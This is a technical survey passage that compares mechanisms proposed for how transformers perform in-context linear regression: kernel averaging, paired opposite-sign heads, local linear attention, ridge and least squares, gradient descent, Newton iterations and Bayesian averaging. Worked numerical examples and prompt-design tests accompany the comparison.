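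The trouble with the raw dot product is the number of examples it needs. A standard measure of how many examples really contribute to a weighted mean is (Σᵢ uᵢ)² / Σᵢ uᵢ², where uᵢ is the weight before normalisation. It equals n if all weights are equal and 1 if a single example has all the weight. For normal inputs, exp(x · x_query) has the mean exp(‖x_query‖²/2), and its square has the mean exp(2‖x_query‖²). For a long prompt this gives

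effective number of examples ≈ n · exp(‖x_query‖²) / exp(2‖x_query‖²) = n · exp(−‖x_query‖²)

The squared length of a typical query equals the dimension d. In one dimension, 40 examples are worth about 15 at a typical query. In five dimensions, about 150 examples are worth one, and in 20 dimensions, about 490 million are. When the formula gives less than 1, the approximation has failed. In practice, the example with the largest dot product then gets almost all the weight, so the head returns roughly that example's output. This also happens in one dimension if the query is far from the origin. At x_query = 3, about 8,000 examples are worth one.

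A distance kernel has the same problem. In 20 dimensions, with σ = 1 and a typical query, about 500 examples give an effective sample size of one, and the prediction is still only half as large as it should be. Abedsoltan and colleagues describe a kernel with no bandwidth to choose, 1/‖xᵢ − x_query‖^d, whose average converges to the best possible prediction at almost every query as the prompt grows, for both linear and nonlinear functions. That guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely long prompts, so it does not ensure accuracy with 40 examples in 20 dimensions.

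A head can predict more accurately by making its scores smaller. If it multiplies the dot product by a number ω below 1, the infinite-context average becomes ω(w · x_query), and multiplying that average by μ = 1/ω restores the correct value. Smaller scores make the weights more even, which raises the effective number of examples to n · exp(−ω²‖x_query‖²). But μ also magnifies the random error, so the variance of the prediction is proportional to exp(ω²‖x_query‖²)/ω². For a typical query, this variance is smallest at ω = 1/√d. In 20 dimensions, the best single head multiplies dot products by about 0.22, and the effective number of examples is about 37 percent of n. Its μ is about 4.5 before a correction for short prompts, which lets the prediction fall outside the range of the example outputs.

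### Two heads with opposite signs

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained models with a single softmax attention layer and no feed-forward network on this task. They used five input dimensions, 40 examples and noise with variance 0.1, and started from random weights. The weights soon settled into a simple pattern in which two numbers describe each head: ω, which multiplies the dot product between inputs, and μ, which multiplies the outputs. A model with one head learned ω ≈ 0.52, close to the theoretical 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and μ ≈ 1.42.

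Models with two heads learned something different. One head had ω ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 3.5, and the other had the same values with minus signs. The negative ω makes the second head attend most to the inputs that point away from the query, and the negative μ subtracts its average from the first head's. Together they compute

ŷ = μ ( Σᵢ αᵢ⁺yᵢ − Σᵢ αᵢ⁻yᵢ )

where αᵢ⁺ and αᵢ⁻ are the softmax weights for the scores ωxᵢ · x_query and −ωxᵢ · x_query. When ω is small, exp(s) ≈ 1 + s, and the weights are nearly even:

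αᵢ⁺ ≈ (1/n)(1 + ω(xᵢ − x̄) · x_query)

αᵢ⁻ ≈ (1/n)(1 − ω(xᵢ − x̄) · x_query)

Here x̄ is the mean context input. Each head alone returns the mean output ȳ plus or minus a small correction. The subtraction cancels the mean, and the large multiplier magnifies what is left:

ŷ ≈ (2μω/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) · x_query

This is the "averaging estimator" from Garg and colleagues' baselines, except that this version first centres the inputs and shrinks the result slightly. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, also gives this result, and a rival account of in-context learning builds on such steps.

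For f(x) = 2x with context inputs 1, 2 and 3, query 5 and ω = 0.1, the positive head averages the outputs to 4.64 and the negative head to 3.36. Both averages lie within the range of the outputs, 2 to 6. Their difference is 1.28, so with μ = 5 the pair predicts 6.40, more than any output in the prompt. The label weights are −1.60, 0 and 1.60. They sum to zero, and raising the first output would lower the prediction, which no kernel average with a fixed distance allows. The correct answer is 10. The pair falls short mainly because the rule assumes inputs with variance 1, and these have variance 2/3.

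He and colleagues proved that the gap between such a model and the gradient step shrinks in proportion to ω, up to logarithmic factors. They also derived an approximate formula for the loss. Among models whose heads have ω of equal magnitude and include both signs, this approximate loss is lowest as ω approaches zero, with 2μω = 1/(1 + (1 + v)d/n), where v is the noise variance. For their experiment, this gives 2μω = 0.88, and the trained two-head model had 0.89. By the same loss formula, the best single head has an error of about 0.27 and the best pair about 0.12, excluding the noise in the answer itself, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1.

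Adding more heads changed almost nothing. In a model with four, one head was positive, two shared the negative role, and one had weights near zero. He and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions, including the linear function 1 + Cx, and the trained pairs of heads still learned nearly the same rule. The shape of the kernel therefore hardly matters here, although it is central to any account based on nearness.

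One layer of this kind does not match the accuracy of least squares. The best possible predictor for noisy linear data is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the weights. He and colleagues proved an upper limit on the ratio of the layer's error to that of ridge regression for large d and n. The limit is about 2.1 for the proportions in their experiment. The layer has a practical advantage over linear attention, which computes a similar sum but divides it by a fixed prompt length. When they tested models on prompts longer than the 40 examples used in training, the error of softmax models kept falling, while the error of linear attention models rose.

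He and colleagues describe their trained models as sums of kernel regressors. Each head does compute a weighted average, but the model as a whole does not, because it subtracts one head's output from the other's. The resulting weights can be negative, and the prediction can fall outside the range of the example outputs. Looking at only one head's attention pattern would also be misleading. The positive head attends slightly more to inputs that resemble the query, as the averaging account predicts, but the model's prediction depends on the difference between the two heads.

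Collins and colleagues reached a different result because they made different assumptions. They allowed one head, fixed its multiplier at 1 and included functions with an intercept, so the head does best by attending to a window around the query. With a free multiplier, a second head and linear functions through the origin, training flattens the window until it covers almost the whole prompt.

### When a gradient step is an average

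"Gradient descent" and "averaging" can also be two names for one computation. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied a classification task in which each prompt has its own set of hidden class centres on a sphere, and each input belongs to the class with the nearest centre. They asked what one step of gradient descent would do, starting from no knowledge, if the classifier worked with a Gaussian kernel instead of the raw inputs. The score of each class turns out to be

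(η/n) Σ K(xᵢ, x_query), summed over the context examples in that class

where η is the learning rate, or step size. This is a vote in which nearby examples count for more. A softmax head computes the same sum and divides it by the total similarity of all examples to the query. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a learning rate that adapts to the context and is smaller when many examples lie near the query.

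In regression, where the yᵢ are numbers, a kernel gradient step with that adaptive rate is exactly the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. So finding that a transformer performs a gradient step does not by itself show that it fits a line, because the result of the step depends on the kernel. A plain dot-product kernel gives a linear rule that extends to any query, while a narrow Gaussian kernel gives a local average.

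In tests with five classes, 100 examples and five dimensions, the predictions of a trained softmax head nearly matched those of an adaptive kernel step. Training had adjusted the kernel's width to the task, which was the main advantage over linear attention. A kernel step with a well-chosen width and a constant learning rate was nearly as accurate as the softmax head, though its predicted probabilities were worse. The adaptive learning rate helped little when the width was fixed at a poor value.

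Most of the trained heads attended to the examples most like the query and copied their labels. Some instead attended to the most distant examples and lowered the probability of those labels. Dragutinović and colleagues call these strategies "selection" and "elimination". Elimination resembles the negative heads in linear regression, and it means that even a single-head model does not always average its nearest examples.

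### Repairing the average

*Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the attention layer to remove the error that averaging makes at the edge of the data. It starts from the fact that a kernel average is the best constant fit near the query. If uᵢ is the kernel weight of example i, the average is the number b that minimises Σ uᵢ(yᵢ − b)². Examples on either side of the query balance each other in the middle of the data, but not at the edge. For f(x) = 2x with context inputs 1, 2 and 3, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 predicts the correct value 4 at the query 2, but it predicts 4.99 at the query 3, although the correct answer, 6, is in the prompt.

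Local linear attention fits a sloping function near the query instead. It finds the intercept b and the slopes W that minimise

Σᵢ uᵢ ‖yᵢ − b − W(xᵢ − x_query)‖² + λ‖W‖²

and predicts b, the value of the fitted function at the query. The penalty λ keeps the slopes moderate. The solution is again a weighted sum of the outputs, with label weights

aᵢ = uᵢ(1 − zᵢ · ρ) / Σⱼ uⱼ(1 − zⱼ · ρ)

where zᵢ = xᵢ − x_query and ρ = (Σⱼ uⱼzⱼzⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σⱼ uⱼzⱼ. These weights sum to one, but the correction 1 − zᵢ · ρ can make some of them negative. If λ is zero and the examples determine the slopes, the weighted mean of the context inputs equals the query exactly. The gap that causes an average's error on linear functions is then gone, and the prediction is correct for every line. When the query lies outside the range of the inputs, only negative weights can achieve this.

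For the running example at the query 5, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Label weights on the outputs 2, 4, 6 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax head, raw dot products | 0.00005, 0.007, 0.993 | 5.99 |
| Two opposite heads, ω = 0.1, μ = 5 | −1.60, 0, 1.60 | 6.40 |
| Local linear attention, σ = 1, λ = 0 | −0.11, −1.77, 2.89 | 10 |

Zuo and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces error for curved functions, if these are steep enough at the edge of the data. With n examples in d dimensions and the best bandwidth, the squared error shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)) for the kernel average and at least as fast as n^(−4/(d+4)) for the local linear fit. If one linear function is fitted to all the data, the error doesn't shrink to zero unless the true function is linear. Both local methods are still slow in 20 dimensions, where cutting the error to a tenth at these rates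 takes about 46 million times as many examples with the average and a million times as many with the local fit.

The layers were compared on sequences of 1,024 examples in 64 dimensions, in which the linear function and the region of the inputs changed at regular intervals. The layers were not trained, so the test measured only what each formula does with the data. As more examples of the current function arrived, the error of local linear attention fell, but the error of softmax attention did not. MesaNet, a layer that fits one regularised least-squares function to everything so far, was the most accurate until the function first changed, but not afterwards. On data from a single linear function, which is what the regression experiments use, a global fit was better than either local method.

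Local linear attention also had the lowest error among trained two-layer models on a similar task. It needs considerably more computation than softmax attention because it solves a system of linear equations at every position. Zuo and colleagues did not test it in a large language model. Standard transformers do not contain this correction within a head, so any transformer that predicts accurately outside the range of the outputs in its prompt must do so by combining heads, rescaling their averages or processing them in later layers.

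## What rival mechanisms predict for the same prompt

Researchers have proposed alternatives to averaging the context examples: least squares, gradient descent, faster methods related to gradient descent, and an average over the functions seen in training. Each gives an exact prediction for the running example (f(x) = 2x, context inputs 1, 2 and 3, query 5), where three-neighbour averaging predicts 4.

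The case for each rival combines stronger and weaker claims. A proof by construction specifies weights that would make a transformer carry out the procedure, which shows that the architecture can implement it but not that training produces such weights. Many of these proofs also omit the softmax, which is hard to analyse, or replace it with ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero). To find out what a trained model implements, researchers compare its predictions with those of the procedure, or examine its weights and internal vectors. Matching predictions are the weaker evidence, because different procedures can give the same answer.

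### Least squares and ridge regression

Ridge regression chooses the weight vector that minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖², where the penalty λ favours small weights. The solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

and λ = 0 gives least squares whenever the inverse exists. In the running example XᵀX = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and Xᵀy = 2 + 8 + 18 = 28, so the slope is 28/(14 + λ). Least squares finds the slope 2 and predicts 10. With λ = 2, the slope is 1.75 and the prediction is 8.75. Shrinking the slope only does harm here, but it helps when the outputs are noisy. If the coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then λ = σ²/τ² gives the lowest expected error.

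The matrix inverse is the hard part for a transformer. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, showed how to build it up one example at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse A⁻¹ when a new input x arrives:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

With λ = 2, the inverse in the running example starts at 1/2 and becomes 1/3, 1/7 and 1/16 after the first, second and third inputs. Multiplying 1/16 by 28 gives the slope 1.75. The formula only divides by a single number, and a transformer can do that with layer normalisation, a standard component that divides each vector by its spread. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers can perform one such update if the length of the internal vectors grows with d². Handling 40 examples one at a time this way would take at least 40 layers.

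Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, avoided the inverse and approached the ridge solution by repeated small corrections. Their construction uses ReLU attention with at most three heads per layer, and the number of layers is

L = ⌈2κ log(BₓB_w / 2ε)⌉ + 1

Here ε is the permitted error, and Bₓ and B_w limit the sizes of the inputs and the weight vector. The condition number κ is 1 when the inputs spread equally in all directions and large when they spread much more in some directions than in others. For κ = 10 and BₓB_w/2ε = 100, the formula gives 94 layers.

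Trained models match least squares with far fewer layers. Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer softmax transformer on prompts of up to 40 noise-free examples in eight dimensions. They measured how far its predictions differed from those of several textbook methods. They also fitted a linear function to the model's predictions at many queries to get an implied weight vector for comparison. The squared difference from least squares, divided by the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, the model's predictions agreed with minimum-norm least squares.

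Three-neighbour averaging fitted the model considerably less well than least squares, whether the neighbours were weighted equally or by the inverse square of their distance. The inverse-square version predicts 4.89 in the running example. Neither version used a learned distance, so the comparison rules out only these two formulas. Another kernel average might still fit, but it would have to reproduce the least-squares answer on nearly every prompt, because the model agrees so closely with least squares.

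When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the algorithm that best matched the model changed from least squares to ridge regression. They varied the noise variance σ² and the coefficient variance τ², and each time the ridge penalty that best described the model was the optimal value, σ²/τ². Bai and colleagues trained a single model on a mix of two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. Its error came close to the best possible at both levels, which no ridge regression with a fixed penalty achieved. The model must therefore adjust its shrinkage to the prompt. Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this by fitting several ridge regressions to some of the examples and testing them on the rest, but the experiment does not show that the trained model works that way.

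The best match also depended on depth, even without noise:

| Layers | Closest textbook method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The middle row seems odd at first, because noise-free data give no reason to shrink the weights. One explanation is that shallow models stop partway through a gradual procedure. In the running example, two gradient descent steps of size 0.1 give a slope of 1.43, the same as ridge regression with λ ≈ 5.6. The length of the models' internal vectors also mattered. Models came close to ridge regression when these vectors had length 16 in eight dimensions and 32 in sixteen, much shorter than the construction requires.

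The main objection to this account is that "least squares" describes the model's answer but not how the model computes it. Akyürek and colleagues studied the computation with probes, small networks trained to predict a quantity from another model's internal vectors. In a four-dimensional problem, a probe could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector from about layer 12, as we would expect if the model computes the second from the first. Probes did significantly worse at recovering Xᵀy from a model trained with one fixed weight vector, which could solve the task without learning from the prompt.

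However, a model may contain a quantity that it does not use. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) gives an example from arithmetic, where a transformer had to find a requested digit of a number written in a given base. Its internal vectors contained quotient-like quantities from the textbook formula. But interventions on the vectors showed that the requested position affected the answer through earlier information, bypassing those quantities. The regression probes lack a causal test of this kind.

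Recent constructions approximate the exact formula more closely. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses linear attention to approximate the closed-form solution for a line, and Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* adds a mask. Both papers study linear attention, so neither explains how the softmax models of Akyürek and colleagues produce their answers.

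### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent on the context examples approaches the least-squares solution in short steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. If the error is half the mean squared error, (1/2n) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², one step of size η from zero leads to the prediction

ŷ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

With η = 0.1, the gradient step in the running example gives a slope of 0.1 × 28/3 ≈ 0.93 and predicts 4.67 at query 5. The label weights, from the farthest example to the nearest, are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. They are positive and sum to one, so for this query the gradient step is a weighted average that favours the nearer examples. At query 10 the weights double and sum to two, so the step is no longer an average. It predicts 9.33, while three-neighbour averaging still predicts 4 and least squares predicts 20.

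A linear attention head computes this sum directly. The key vectors hold the context inputs, the query vector holds x_query, and the value vectors hold the outputs multiplied by η/n. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a layer that can be stacked. The layer makes a prediction and also subtracts the current line's fitted value from each output in the prompt. In the running example, the outputs 2, 4 and 6 become 1.07, 2.13 and 3.20, and a second layer fits those remainders.

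To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. The trained layers had the same error as one gradient step with the best step size, and nearly the same predictions. Their weights also agreed with the constructed ones. After a correction for scale, a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same error as either. When test inputs came from a wider range than the training inputs, the errors of the trained layer and the gradient step increased similarly. These results are good evidence that a trained single linear attention layer implements the gradient step.

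The match is looser with softmax attention. One softmax head could not reach the accuracy of a gradient step, and two heads with opposite signs came closer but also fell short. In these experiments each input shared a position with its output. When von Oswald and colleagues put them at separate positions, as Garg and colleagues had done, a two-layer model matched one gradient step rather than two. The first layer seemed to combine each input with its output, since its result at each position came to depend strongly on the neighbouring position just before the model's error dropped. This copying resembles the first half of an induction head. The researchers could train the model successfully only with a softmax in that layer.

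### What training does to the step size

The prediction of a gradient step depends heavily on η, which training has to set. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out what it becomes in one linear attention layer. They analysed gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, on inputs from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Λ. From suitable starting weights, training converges to

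ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

where N is the number of examples in each training prompt, M is the number in the test prompt, and tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of the input coordinates. This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The matrix Γ⁻¹ replaces the step size, so the step can be longer in directions where the inputs vary little.

This result is stronger than a construction because it proves that training arrives at the rule, but it covers only linear attention with a particular kind of initialization. It also explains why the rule becomes inaccurate when the spread of the inputs changes. Least squares corrects for the spread of the prompt's inputs, while Γ reflects the spread of the training inputs and stays the same for every prompt. If the variance of the prompt's inputs is four times that of the training inputs, the prediction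 is about four times too large.

If the layer is trained on one-dimensional standard normal inputs with 40 examples per prompt, Γ equals 1.05. In the running example, the layer then computes a slope of (28/3)/1.05 ≈ 8.9 and predicts 44.4 at query 5. It overshoots, as the averaging estimator did with its prediction of 46.7, because both are scaled for smaller inputs than those in the prompt. One gradient step can therefore predict 4.67 or 44.4 on the same prompt, depending on the step size, so a test of this mechanism has to fix the step size beforehand or estimate it from other prompts.

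Zhang and colleagues proved that a linear layer remains fragile to changes in the input distribution, even after training on prompts with varied distributions. The large nonlinear transformers they trained were more robust to these changes, especially after varied training, so the formula for one layer does not describe those larger models well.

A concurrent paper, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), studied the same one-layer model and also characterised points where training can stop in deeper linear models. *Context Collapse* (2026) still uses multi-layer linear transformers because they allow an exact analysis. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies softmax models with several layers, but its task is classification. Normalised gradient descent takes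 its direction from the gradient and sets the step length separately.

### Many steps in few layers

A single step is too inaccurate to explain a model that matches least squares, but more steps improve the prediction. In the running example, each step of size 0.1 leaves 53 percent of the previous error in the slope, so the predictions at query 5 are 4.67, 7.16 and 8.48 after one, two and three steps, and 9.98 after ten. In higher dimensions the error shrinks at a different rate in each direction. The slowest direction determines how many steps are needed, and this number grows in proportion to κ, so a transformer that takes one step per layer soon has too few layers.

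The deeper linear models that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than one plain gradient step per layer, and a variant of gradient descent called GD++ described them well. Before each new step, GD++ multiplies every input by I − γXᵀX, where γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are most spread out. Suppose γ = 0.05 and XᵀX has eigenvalues 1 and 9, which are the total squared lengths of the inputs along two perpendicular directions. The transformation changes the eigenvalues to 0.90 and 2.72, so κ falls from 9 to about 3 and the next steps make faster progress. A two-layer model that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ in both weights and predictions. A five-layer model matched it closely in predictions once each layer had its own η and γ, but the comparison of weights no longer worked.

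For softmax models, the most detailed evidence points to something faster still. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared a trained transformer with iterative Newton, a method that improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, and ŵₖ = MₖXᵀy

This is a second-order method, meaning it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Subtracting both sides from the exact inverse shows that every iteration squares the relative error. If M₀ is 0.1/3 in the running example, the starting prediction is 4.67, the same as after one gradient step. The relative error then falls from 0.53 to 0.28, 0.081 and 0.0065, and the predictions are 7.16, 9.19 and 9.93. Three iterations give the same prediction as eight gradient steps, and k iterations give the same prediction as 2ᵏ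 steps. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S, which changes the numbers, but each iteration still squares the error.

Their transformer had 12 layers with softmax attention and learned from prompts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They froze the trained model and fitted a new output map to each layer to get predictions from it. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, that produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last layers essentially computed least squares.

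The methods differed more on a harder task, in which Fu and colleagues gave half the input directions 100 times the variance of the other half and drew new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had with evenly spread inputs. Because the directions kept changing, no single preconditioning matrix like the Γ⁻¹ of Zhang and colleagues could have made up for the uneven spread. These results are strong evidence against gradient descent, either plain or with a fixed preconditioning matrix, as an account of the deeper softmax model.

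The match between Newton iterations and layers is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also showed a steady correspondence with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. But their construction uses ReLU attention without a causal mask and performs one iteration per layer, while the trained model seems to perform three, so the model cannot be following it literally. The fitted output maps measure what can be read from a layer, but the model may not use that prediction in the next layer.

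The two camps are also less distinct than their names suggest. Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton and converge at second-order rates. The experiments most firmly support the finding about speed of convergence. The models were also trained only on regression, and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) disputes that the gradient-descent account extends to real language models.

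### An average over training functions

The last rival is also an average, but it averages functions and not examples. Suppose a model saw only M different weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾ in training, all equally often, with noise of variance σ² in the outputs. The predictor with the lowest possible training error then follows from Bayes' rule, which weights each function by how well it explains the prompt:

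ŵ = Σₘ pₘ w⁽ᵐ⁾, where pₘ is proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ᵐ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The weights pₘ are positive and sum to one, like those of a softmax head, so the prediction lies between the smallest and largest predictions of the training functions. It can fall outside the range of the outputs in the prompt.

Suppose the training slopes were −1, 1 and 2.5, and σ² = 0.25. For the running example, the squared errors of these slopes sum to 126, 14 and 3.5. The slope 2.5 gets more than a billion times the weight of the slope 1, so the model predicts 12.5 at query 5. This prediction is well above every output in the prompt, but it is wrong because the correct slope was not in the training set. Doubling all three outputs would leave the prediction at 12.5, since 2.5 would still be the closest training slope, while the least-squares prediction would rise from 10 to 20.

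In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when models behave like this. They trained eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of up to 16 noisy examples in eight dimensions, varying M while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. A transformer could in principle store the M weight vectors in its learned matrices and score each against the prompt, but their evidence covers only the models' predictions, and they did not propose a circuit.

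With up to about 64 training functions, the models followed the Bayesian average. They were nearly optimal on functions from training and poor on new ones. With more functions, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, the optimal rule if the weight vectors come from a full normal distribution. They approached ridge regression much faster than the Bayesian average did and became far better than it on new functions. At 32,768 training functions, a model did as well as ridge regression even on weight vectors halfway between two from training.

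Raventós and colleagues gave the models more prompts per function to test whether they had simply not trained long enough to learn so many functions. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, the extra data moved the models towards the Bayesian average, as expected. Above it, the extra data moved them towards ridge regression, although the Bayesian average would have had a lower training error. They also trained smaller models for up to two million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold for those models did not move. Imprecise memory does not explain the result either, because a blurred version of the Bayesian average, which surrounds each training function with similar ones, was less accurate on new functions than the transformer.

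The main objection to the Bayesian account is that, with enough variety in training, the models depart from the Bayesian average over the functions they saw. The objection applies only to averaging over that finite set, because ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer when weight vectors are normally distributed. The threshold for this departure rose from roughly 16,000 training functions in eight dimensions to 65,000 in 32, and it was lower for smaller models and for training that penalised large weights. Below the threshold, the smaller models first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it towards the Bayesian average as training continued.

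The regression experiments of Garg and colleagues and of Akyürek and colleagues draw a new function for every prompt, so the ridge prediction applies to them. In one dimension, though, the training slopes are so dense that the Bayesian average and ridge regression predict almost the same thing, except for slopes outside the usual range, where the Bayesian average cannot go beyond the steepest training slope. Naim and colleagues have proposed a looser version of this idea for their one-dimensional models, which relies on projections stored during training.

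### When one prompt cannot decide

For the context inputs 1, 2 and 3 with outputs 2, 4 and 6, the mechanisms predict:

| Mechanism | Query 5 | Query 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-neighbour averaging | 4 | 4 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | 4.67 | 9.33 |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 7.16 | 14.3 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 2 | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| Newton, three iterations from M₀ = 0.1/3 | 9.93 | 19.9 |
| Least squares | 10 | 20 |
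| Bayesian average over slopes −1, 1 and 2.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| One preconditioned step, trained on standard normal inputs | 44.4 | 88.9 |

At query 5, an answer near 4.3 would fit three-neighbour averaging and a small gradient step about equally well. With a step size of 0.086, both would predict 4. Moving the query to 10 distinguishes them, because the gradient step's prediction doubles while the average stays the same.

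For these examples, ridge regression with λ = 16 and one gradient step of size 0.1 both give the slope 28/30 ≈ 0.93. Their predictions match at every query, so an experimenter has to change the examples to tell them apart. If the context inputs are instead 2, 4 and 6 and the outputs 4, 8 and 12, the function is still f(x) = 2x, but at query 5 the gradient step predicts 18.7 and ridge regression predicts 7.8.

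## How to design prompts that separate averaging from fitting

A prompt can separate two mechanisms only if they predict clearly different answers to it. Comparing the label weights, the numbers aᵢ in ŷ = Σ aᵢyᵢ, shows where averaging and least squares must differ. The results below are derived from the formulas unless an experiment is named.

### The label weights of each method

A transformer that combines earlier outputs is not necessarily averaging, because least squares also combines them. In all these methods the weights depend only on the context inputs and the query:

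| Method | Label weight of example i |
|---|---|
| k-NN | 1/k for the k nearest examples, otherwise 0 |
| Kernel average | K(xᵢ, x_query) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x_query) |
| One gradient step | (η/n) xᵢ · x_query |
| Least squares, no intercept | x_queryᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ |
| Least squares, line with intercept | 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)(x_query − x̄) / nV |

Averaging needs weights that are non-negative, sum to one and fall with distance from the query. In the running example (f(x) = 2x, context inputs 1, 2 and 3, query 5), the least-squares weights with an intercept are −1.17, 0.33 and 1.83, so one is negative. Without an intercept, they are 0.36, 0.71 and 1.07, which sum to 2.14. The gradient step with η = 0.1 meets all the conditions at this query. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that the step is closely related to kernel smoothing.

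Least squares can also produce a weighted average that favours the nearer examples. At the query 2.6, for instance, its weights with an intercept are 0.03, 0.33 and 0.63. The first weight turns negative when the query passes 2.67, which is still between two examples. Weights measured at a single query therefore can't establish that a model averages. An experimenter has to follow them as the query moves, because least-squares weights keep changing at a constant rate while the weights of an average stay between 0 and 1.

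The weights also determine whether a method is accurate. As with a single softmax head, a method predicts a noise-free linear function correctly for every w only if the weighted sum of the inputs, Σ aᵢxᵢ, equals the query. Least squares meets this condition whenever the context inputs span the input space. An average can meet it only if the query lies in the convex hull of the context inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them.

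In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest input to the largest. With 40 examples and a query from the same distribution, the query falls inside it with probability 39/41, or 95 percent. In 20 dimensions with standard normal inputs, the query can be inside only if some example reaches at least as far as the query in the query's direction, which happens with probability below 0.5 percent.

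An average can still be right by luck for one function, so it helps to keep the inputs and the query fixed and change only the function. If the query lies outside the convex hull of the example inputs, no average whose weights depend only on the inputs can be right for every linear function.

### Measuring the weights of a trained model

If a model's label weights do not depend on the outputs, the derivative ∂ŷ/∂yᵢ equals aᵢ. Neural network training software can compute this derivative for any prompt. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for transformers trained on linear functions, but *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) reports it for five models of a related kind, called tabular foundation models. These are pretrained networks that predict one column of a table from the others, given complete rows as examples.

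Nguyen and colleagues called the derivative "label sensitivity" and tested whether it stays the same when the outputs change, as it must for both a kernel average and least squares. On four datasets, with 256 example rows per prompt, it changed in all five models. A model could produce such changes by transforming each output separately, for instance by damping extreme values, and adding the results. The researchers therefore calculated the share of the effect that no such model could produce, because it comes from one output changing the influence of another. This share averaged 63 percent. It was at least 29 percent in the trained models on two of the datasets, and at most 3.4 percent in randomly initialised copies, so the interaction appears with training.

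These results are equally strong evidence against a fixed kernel average and against least squares as exact descriptions of the tabular models, though either might still be a fair approximation. Nguyen and colleagues redrew the outputs from the same task and fitted one fixed set of weights to a model's predictions. Those weights explained a median of 72 percent of the variation.

*DETAIL* (2024) also scores the influence of each example in a prompt, but it computes the scores from a kernel regression fitted to the model's internal vectors. Because this method assumes that the model uses a mechanism like kernel regression, its scores can't be used to test whether it does.

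If the outputs do affect the weights, the derivative has a second part:

∂ŷ/∂yᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ yⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂yᵢ

A negative derivative then rules out a kernel average with a fixed distance, but not one that recomputes its distances from the outputs. One check is to multiply each derivative by its output and add the results. With fixed weights, the sum equals the prediction, as in −1.17 × 2 + 0.33 × 4 + 1.83 × 6 = 10 (before rounding). If the sum differs from the prediction, the weights depend on the outputs or the model adds a constant.

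Nguyen and colleagues also found that a model's derivatives can change with the outputs even when the model applies fixed weights to every input it receives. The tabular software standardises the outputs before the network receives them, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Training therefore never constrains how the network would respond to outputs with another mean or spread, but an ordinary derivative includes that response. The researchers corrected for this by using only the part of the derivatives that affects predictions on standardised outputs.

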